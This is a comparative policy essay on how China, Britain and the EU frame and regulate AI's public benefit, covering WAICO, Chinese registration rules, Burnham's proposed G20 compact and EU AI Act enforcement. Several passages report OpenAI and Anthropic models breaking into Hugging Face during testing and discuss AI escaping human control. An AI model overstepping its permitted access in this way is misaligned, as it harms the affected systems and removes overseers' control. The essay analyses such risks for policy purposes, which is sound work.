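Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement commits WAICO to a people-centred approach and to AI that will "benefit all humanity". China Central Television's *More Countries Sign the Agreement* (2026) reported eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July. The Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by November.

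The best description of WAICO's structure comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. The organisation's three priorities are building members' AI skills, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. None of these functions gives it authority over AI developers, and SESEC's account does not suggest that it could order a member to share a model or a chip.

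Of the 37 member countries on SESEC's list, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa and five in Latin America and the Caribbean. SESEC counts the other three, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, as European. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Britain or any European Union country. A Chinese exchange centre estimates that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China itself makes up a good part of both.

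WAICO is not yet operating. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) approved ratification of the agreement on 6 November. Xinhua's *More Countries Welcome to Join* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said three days later that China was the first to ratify and would keep pushing to get the organisation running. Nobody can tell whether it will distribute technology or mostly hold meetings until it has a budget and a programme.

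WAICO is also somewhat inconsistent with China's stated preferences. The 2023 Initiative supported discussions on an AI institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Qing Yuan also complains that too many forums already work on AI governance without coordinating.

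### Whose interests the universal language serves

A sceptic would say that all this is ordinary statecraft described in generous terms. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, then American chip controls, which hurt China most, are unjust. If everyone must respect national sovereignty, foreigners should not criticise Chinese censorship. Cheap models win users for Chinese companies, and engineers who learn on Chinese systems are likely to buy more of them. Caixin Global sees WAICO as a sign that Beijing wants to lead in global AI standards and infrastructure. SESEC says it resembles the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will get real pluralism or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

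Most of this is correct, but it concerns motives. A clinic in Kenya that runs a free Chinese model is no worse off because Moonshot hoped to win market share. Open weights also have an advantage over most aid and trade, because the giver can't take them back. If China quarrelled with Kenya next year, the clinic could keep using the model it had already downloaded.

The models reflect some of China's politics. Chinese chatbots tend to refuse questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or to answer with the official line. But a user who has a model's weights can retrain it. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to remove the censorship.

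The sceptic's better argument is that future releases are not guaranteed, since no Chinese law or treaty obliges a company to publish its next model. Developers release weights because it suits them, and they may stop once they lead the field or need the revenue, or if the government decides that a model is too dangerous or too valuable to give away. The transfers that have already happened are real, but future ones are too uncertain to plan a health service around.

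Having the models also does not by itself give a country a say in how they develop. *AI for the Common Good* (Paraná, 2026), an opinion piece by a Dublin sociologist in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, proposes judging China and the United States partly by how far they help other countries shape the technology's future. Paraná would like public, regional or multilateral bodies to support computing capacity and some general-purpose models. WAICO could become such a body, but on present plans it would introduce buyers to sellers, with China, its host, as the main seller.

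### The duties that bind at home

Inside China, AI companies have had enforceable duties for several years under a series of regulations, most of them issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the country still has no single national AI law.

China's central rules on generative AI are a set of interim measures that took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first assess the chatbot's security and register it. The company files its test results, blocked keywords and a description of its training data with the regulator's provincial office, which tests the service before the national office adds it to a public list. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, from subversion to discrimination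 and the leaking of personal information. To meet the standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of another bank. The second bank includes harmless questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

| Duty | What the public gains | What the state gains |
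|---|---|---|
| Registration before launch | Somebody tests the service for bias, privacy leaks and other harms | A veto over every influential chatbot |
| Content rules | Bans on obscenity, ethnic hatred and violence | Bans on subversion and on harming the national image; a duty to uphold "core socialist values" |
| Labels on AI-made content, since September 2025 | People can tell a synthetic video from a real one | Hidden data in the file that helps officials trace where it came from |
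| Rules on recommendation algorithms, since 2022 | Protection of couriers' pay and rest; limits on charging customers different prices | A duty to promote mainstream values |

The courier rule is the duty that most clearly serves ordinary people. It requires delivery platforms, which had set riders' deadlines by algorithm, to protect riders' pay, working hours and rest. The ban on harming the national image mainly serves the state. The interests of the public and the state largely coincide on labels for AI-generated content. A forged recording of a politician can mislead voters or savers as well as embarrass the politician. Ordinary people need the warning more than officials do when, for example, someone fakes a video call from a pensioner's grandson.

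Protecting the public and protecting the government conflict when the government itself is at fault. If a dam failed and officials understated the death toll, labels and bans on false information would help stop invented footage, but officials could use the same bans against residents who posted the true figure. The rules don't provide for an independent judge to decide what is false. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister of state security listed a threat to the political regime among six principal risks of AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, goes further and argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

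Companies that ignore the 2023 measures face warnings, orders to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. They can also face penalties under older laws on data and cybersecurity. Losing the Chinese market would hurt a large developer far more than the million-dollar fine in California's SB 53. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't protect users elsewhere, or anyone endangered by a model that a company is still testing in private.

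### November 2026: a faster law and a warning about survival

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the country would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Zhou Yifei (2026) reports the details in *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?*. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the agency, promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, with regular reviews to remove provisions that no longer work. Companies would disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities without being asked. Wang also promised closer monitoring of job losses, social insurance suited to new kinds of work, special protection for children and the elderly, and measures against emotional dependence on chatbots.

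These promises are closer to what people need from AI policy than anything in the Action Plan, and a statute could make several of them binding. For now, they have no date other than that of the five-year plan, which runs to 2030. Another official at the same briefing said that emerging pillar industries, which include more than AI, should double their output to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the plan. He also said that safety had to come first.

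Qing Yuan's essay appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. Most of it repeats familiar complaints about fragmented governance and export controls, but Qing Yuan also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations, with "major safety risks that threaten human survival". An intelligence explosion usually means AI systems rapidly improving themselves or building better successors, which is how many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is looser. Some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of progress, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

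Such an essay has no legal force. *Qiushi* is the official theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, and officials across the country read it to learn which ideas the leadership considers acceptable. An official who wants money for research on losing control of AI can now cite the essay. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls its language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the byline, "Qing Yuan", is apparently a pen name, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a sign of a change in policy.

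Official media had raised safety concerns before the November essay. In February, *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, 2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper, urged countries to "slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety". In July, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, used the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face to argue that loss of control was no longer science fiction, and blamed American neglect of safety. The November essay appeared in *Qiushi* itself and did not limit the danger to American models.

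Neither the essay nor the government has endorsed slowing down. Rao reports that Beijing rejected American calls to do so, and Qing Yuan recommends better monitoring, emergency plans and red lines to keep AI under human control at all times. That goal is in tension with the policy on open models. Qing Yuan notes that criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model after release can't recall the copies. Chinese developers answer that open weights let security teams inspect and adapt a model for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That is a good argument for today's models but a weaker one for a system that might threaten human survival, because one careless user could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

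On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's own short account of the meeting gave little more detail. The planned law may therefore be a better guide to how seriously Beijing takes the warning. The current registration rules apply only once a company offers its model to the public. Such rules would not have covered one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because it was still unreleased. Life-cycle standards could close this gap if they bind developers during training and testing, and if someone outside the company checks that they comply.

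## The United Kingdom: benefit on condition of human control

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made the warning about losing control of AI part of the official promise, whereas in China it has come mainly from essays. Burnham, who took office in July 2026, says AI can do a great deal of good provided humans stay in charge of it. He wants other governments to agree on this before Britain passes its own AI law, so for now the condition does not bind any developer.

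### Burnham's line in the sand

Burnham set out his position on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who regularly question the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, argues that AI could transform healthcare, create good jobs and drive growth. But it warns that developers are approaching recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement, and that people might then be unable to understand or control the result. It concludes that elected governments should shape the technology's future, starting with an agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

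Burnham's main evidence was a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. He read out its conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI added that it was highly uncertain about this. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

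Burnham also told the MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is worrying, but keeping humans in control of AI would not stop most of these attacks, because they presumably come from criminals whose AI does exactly what they want.

Human control doesn't guarantee public benefit either, because a company or a dictator could have perfect control of a superintelligence and use it purely for private ends. Burnham partly addresses this by referring to elected governments, but he is taking his proposal to the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Saudi Arabia.

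He hopes that the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The proposal came within weeks of the Paris Call and the UN secretary-general's call for a global framework. Its four elements resemble the recommendations that MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had made twelve days earlier in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's own arrangements, and the last column of the table draws on that list.

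| Element | What the Compact would ask for | What British law requires of frontier developers now |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Nothing specific, and no regulator has a dedicated power to halt a release |
| Disclosure | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty to report AI incidents |
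| Independent checks | Outside experts, perhaps based inside the companies, check how developers manage risks | No duty to let testers in |
| Beneficial use | Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it from bad actors | General laws such as data protection, but no special safeguards for releasing a model's weights |

Britain is thus asking the world to agree to several things that it does not yet require at home.

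### The growth plan that came first

Burnham inherited a policy that was mostly about growth. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Keir Starmer's government. It appeared in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. Under the plan, the public would gain from a richer economy and from better public services as hospitals, schools and councils adopted AI. A year later, in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd still described AI's potential for the country as scientific innovation, public service reform and economic growth.

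Using OECD estimates, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Divided equally, that would be roughly £5,800 a year for each person in Britain. But the estimate covers only the total, so it could be accurate even if most of the money went to a few shareholders.

The plan's recommendations are much easier to check than a promise of growth. In its own review, the government counted 38 of the 50 as met by January 2026. Three of the recommendations show how uneven progress has been.

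The first concerned compute. The plan recommended that the government expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 specialised chips, came fully into service in July 2025. This is a public benefit, since users do not have to pay commercial prices, but an earlier government had ordered it in 2023. Ministers then set a target of 420 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), about 20 times what Isambard supplies. Most of the promised expansion therefore depended on machines not yet built.

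The second recommendation was for AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning decisions and power connections. The government named the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, when it published the plan, and had named five by January 2026. Local people gain only once somebody builds there, and even then a data centre employs few people for its size.

Ministers have made much less progress on copyright. The plan recommended changing the law to make it easier for developers to train models on published work. Musicians, writers and other artists objected strongly. In June 2026 a peer quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026) complained that the issue "continues to be kicked down the road" while companies took creative work without consent or payment. The change would benefit some members of the public by making others worse off, and because the plan measures benefit by growth, it gives no guidance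 on whether that is fair.

### What the AI Security Institute can require

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI is a directorate of a government department. It has no statute of its own and relies on developers' consent to test their models. Some of its cooperation is based on written understandings that normally create no legal duties, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

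The AI Security Institute (AISI) can ask for a model, test it, tell the developer what is wrong and warn ministers, but it cannot make a company hand over a model, report an incident, fix a fault or delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that AISI "is not a regulator". AISI has not asked for powers to compel companies in its current work on technical standards either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute as "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

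Voluntary testing has achieved a good deal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Companies that cooperate willingly may also give testers what a law could not, such as frank conversations with company engineers.

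But developers can stop cooperating at any time. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Computer Weekly described MPs' concern in 2024 over reports that AISI could not access some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit the year before. Depending on developers for access to future models also gives AISI a reason to be tactful about the models it is testing.

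Burnham has offered money and expertise rather than powers. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't give the share for testing. The government also intends to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment and broke into a British hospital's records, the hospital might have to report the attack within a day, but the developer would have no general duty to report the escape.

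### Whether a British law should wait

Burnham's Labour Party had already promised a law. In January 2025, the month of the Action Plan, the government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed specific legislation and said it would soon consult on it (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The law firm Wiggin quotes the law's purpose as "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". A year later a member of the Lords, quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026), complained that the government had stalled and that companies did not know what to prepare for.

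On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the most detailed recent demand for a bill. It is mainly about what AI already does to people in Britain. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public without consent. The people affected often don't know that AI was involved, and decisions are hard to explain or challenge because the systems are opaque.

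Existing law covers some of this, but the committee thinks the coverage is patchy and that no single body coordinates it. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them dedicated to it. Developers can also use contracts to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, even though these organisations are often less able to find or prevent a fault. The committee therefore wants a dedicated AI regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including duties on developers to look for risks in their own systems.

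Ministers replied on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline, and stressed the role of the existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is no timetable for a bill. In September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had kept the option open, writing to Byrne that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration (Narayan 2026).

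The case for waiting rests largely on Britain's limited reach. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and a British law cannot easily control what they do abroad. It could regulate what they sell in Britain, but the market is small enough that a company might delay a product there or stop cooperating with AISI. Developers also find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. In Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Burnham described Britain's role as that of an "honest broker", and it may be easier for Britain to bring the United States and China together if it has not committed itself to a detailed law.

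Those who want a domestic law first can point out that international agreement may never come. Hours before Burnham made his offer at the United Nations in September, Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Burnham concedes that governments may have to start on safeguards before the G20 summit. Under a previous government, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024) agreed that Britain "should not delay domestic action while awaiting international consensus", though the action it meant was work by existing regulators. A country with a working statute would also have an example to show others.

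Much of this disagreement disappears when the proposed laws are considered separately. The human rights committee is largely concerned with British employers, prisons and police forces. Parliament can regulate these without foreign agreement, and a G20 agreement is unlikely to settle how a British prison profiles its inmates. Waiting makes more sense for rules on how foreign companies train frontier models, but some duties on those companies would add little work. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and a company probably wouldn't leave Britain because it had to send a copy of the same report there.

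### The Compact under the five questions

Burnham told MPs that he wanted "the maximum benefit for humankind", an aim broader than the American strategy's and as broad as the Chinese one's. But most countries will have no seat when the G20 negotiates the Compact, so their people would depend on others to represent them.

They would mainly receive protection, through systems that people can stop, honest information about risks, and checks by someone other than the developer. The fourth element mentions science and medicine but includes no promise of medicines, a share of profits or access to a model. It could even reduce access, because Burnham wants developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", and someone would have to decide who those are. China may well object, because its promise to poorer countries relies heavily on open-weight models, whose developers cannot choose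 who uses them.

Developers would do most of the work under the first three elements, as in the White House Accord. But governments would agree the Compact, and Burnham has not specified whether each would have to pass a law binding its own companies, or who the independent experts would be. It matters a good deal who appoints and pays these experts and whether they may publish. At the Liaison Committee, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

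The only firm dates are for the negotiations, and developers face no deadlines. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The target for agreement is November 2027, according to Business Quarter. If AISI is right about the pace of progress, a year of talks followed by national legislation could be too slow.

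Burnham has not proposed any penalty for a government or company that breaks the Compact. The G20 has no court or inspectorate, and its declarations are not legally binding, so enforcement would have to come from national laws or a separate treaty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has begun taking evidence on a global convention for 2027, which could create legal duties for the states that ratified it. Until then, a Compact signed in Manchester would be enforceable in Britain only if Parliament passed the kind of law Burnham has put off.

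## The European Union: public aims tied to enforceable law

The European Union already has the kind of law that Burnham has put off. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies whose general-purpose models break the rules. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued only ethics guidelines and recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The Act's duties mainly protect people from harm. To spread the benefits of AI, the EU relies on public spending, which nobody can claim in court.

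### What the purpose clause does

The Act's purpose, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, is to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation.

The recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the lawmakers give their reasons, go into more detail. Recital 4, in the text from the Council of the EU, credits AI with "a wide array of economic, environmental and societal benefits". According to DATUREX's *Recital 2*, the Act should also boost employment and make the EU a leader in trustworthy AI. Recital 1 stops member states from restricting AI products in ways the Act doesn't authorise. The language is commercial because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and they give it no general power to promote the common good.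 The Act rests mainly on the power to regulate the single market.

If an article can be read two ways, a court should prefer the reading that serves the law's purpose clause, but nobody can sue a company merely for failing to be human-centric. Recitals also guide how courts interpret the articles but do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Article 1 gives a judge only modest help because it lists protection and innovation side by side, so lawyers on both sides of a dispute can quote it.

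### Duties on the most capable models

The duties depend partly on how much computing was used to train a model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Article 51 presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, a danger of large-scale harm from its advanced abilities. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which is useful because developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing.

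Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The developer must:

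1. test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
2. assess and reduce the systemic risks;
3. report serious incidents without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the relevant risks.

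These duties are broad, so a code of practice published in July 2025 spells them out in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for reporting incidents, giving developers two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, with some exceptions.

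Signing the code is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in some other way. Euronews (2025) reported that such a company could expect more scrutiny. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The code therefore has more force than the White House Accord, although both began as promises.

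The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has powers that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or hire independent experts to do so, and obtain access to source code. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that it can also order a developer to correct a fault or take a model off the market.

### What a fine could cost

Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the maximum fine for a general-purpose model developer is 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, for example, 3 percent would be only €3 million, so it could be fined up to €15 million.

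The actual fine may be far lower. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can then appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For a large developer, losing the EU market could be worse than the fine. If the company in the example earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU from one model, an order to withdraw the model would put €5 billion a year at risk. The Commission might hesitate to give such an order, since European hospitals and businesses would lose the model too.

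### Protection from harm and a share of the gains

The Act is fairly firm on four of the five questions. It protects people in the EU, assigns duties to the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it, sets dates and provides for fines. Its answer to the second question, what people are to receive, is narrower, because no article requires a developer to share profits, lower its prices or give the public access to a model.

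Some of the protective duties give people information they can use. A novelist can check the published summary of a model's training content for signs that the developer used pirated books. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) says these rules are meant to help people protect themselves against deception and misinformation.

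Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system, such as one that decides who qualifies for welfare. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A town council would have to consider whether its welfare software might wrongly reject disabled applicants, but it wouldn't have to show that the software makes anyone better off. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027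 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Article 59 comes closer to promoting benefits. It concerns regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which companies and public bodies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. In a sandbox, a developer may reuse personal data that somebody lawfully collected for another purpose, if the project serves a substantial public interest in one of these fields:

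- public safety and health
- the environment and climate
- sustainable energy
- transport and critical infrastructure
- public administration and services

A team could, for instance, train a cancer-detection system on old hospital scans if anonymous or synthetic data were not enough. It would have to keep the data isolated, make no decisions about the patients from it and delete it afterwards. Article 59 permits such projects but does not require them, and a company that developed the cancer detector could charge as much as buyers would pay.

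### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the high-risk rules before most of them had taken effect. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
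| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must ensure it | Organisations must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Open to developers of high-risk systems | Open to more developers and users, where strictly necessary |
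| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems from the same company as the underlying model | Also systems from the same corporate group, and AI in very large platforms and search engines |

The amendment left the duties on frontier models in place. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against seeing it as a broad pause in regulation. The amendment's supporters mainly argue that companies would have had to follow rules without knowing what satisfied them, because the technical standards that tell them how to comply and the national bodies that check compliance were both late. The lawmakers maintain that the changes do not reduce protection.

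That is hard to accept for the period of the delay. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 will lack protections the original Act would have given them. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules mostly don't apply to systems already on the market unless their developers significantly change the design. More systems will now qualify for that exemption.

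Critics also see a political motive. Satariano and Kang of the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and turned a supposed blueprint into a cautionary tale, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). When the Commission proposed its wider digital package, which also covered data protection, a coalition of civil society groups called it a historic rollback of digital rights. The new ban on "nudification" apps is a gain, though, because it protects people from a harm that the original Act had not specifically prohibited.

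### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

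The hardest case concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

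The companies have a serious defence, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned the attacks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case is probably easier for any model that was already on sale, because the developer had to manage the model's risks throughout its life. The timing may also complicate a case against OpenAI, because its models broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

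Europeans who want strict enforcement also have reason to worry about capacity. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The unit can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, but the companies still know far more about their models. An open letter that Uuk describes, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

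Many of the duties that matter most in daily life depend on national authorities, and governments have been slow to act. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline was in August 2025. A Europe-wide right to protection from biased hiring systems does much less for people in a country that has nobody to investigate complaints.

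### Public money for chips and adoption

The EU's spending plans come closer than the Act to offering people a benefit. "I want this continent to become an AI Continent", Virkkunen told the ECA Journal (2026), a magazine of the EU's auditors. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, supports "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with technical help. European researchers, start-ups and small companies can apply for computing time there, often for free. The EU had selected 19 sites by October 2025.

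The plan also includes up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. They are part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. Private companies have pledged about €150 billion of the €200 billion, and their investors will expect a return. A gigafactory could strengthen Europe's economy without offering most Europeans anything they couldn't buy from an American company.

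The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 puts around €1 billion from existing EU programmes towards the use of AI in industry and the public sector, including AI-supported medical screening centres. That is a little over €2 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. The money could still do a lot of good if it helped hospitals find diseases earlier, but a patient has no right to an AI-assisted scan, and neither plan penalises the Commission for missing a target.

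### Germany's funding for the common good

Germany has gone further in making the common good, or *Gemeinwohl*, a separate funding category. Its 2018 AI strategy made responsible AI oriented to the common good one of three main aims. The federal government planned to spend €3 billion by 2025 and in 2020 raised the figure to €5 billion, though most of that was for research, industry and computing in general.

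The projects with an explicit public purpose were much smaller. The environment ministry planned €150 million for its programme on AI for the environment and climate, or 3 percent of the €5 billion. The programme supported projects such as KInsecta, which developed an open-source device that identifies insects with a camera and a wingbeat sensor so that volunteers can help track their decline, and PlasticObs+, which used aircraft and image recognition to find plastic waste in water. The labour ministry offered prizes of up to €20,000 for ideas for socially useful AI through its Civic Innovation Platform. It also worked with the environment and family ministries to set up Civic Coding, a network that gives such projects advice and contacts.

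KInsecta fits the philosophers' idea of the common good rather well. Insects pollinate crops for everybody, the volunteers help look after a shared interest, and anyone may copy the design. The grants also create a modest legal duty, since a recipient that misuses the money may have to pay it back. But a grant usually pays for developing a tool and ends before the tool has a permanent operator. Volunteers with a working insect counter still need somebody to repair the sensors and pay for the servers afterwards.

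## Canada and Singapore: benefit through access, skills and adoption

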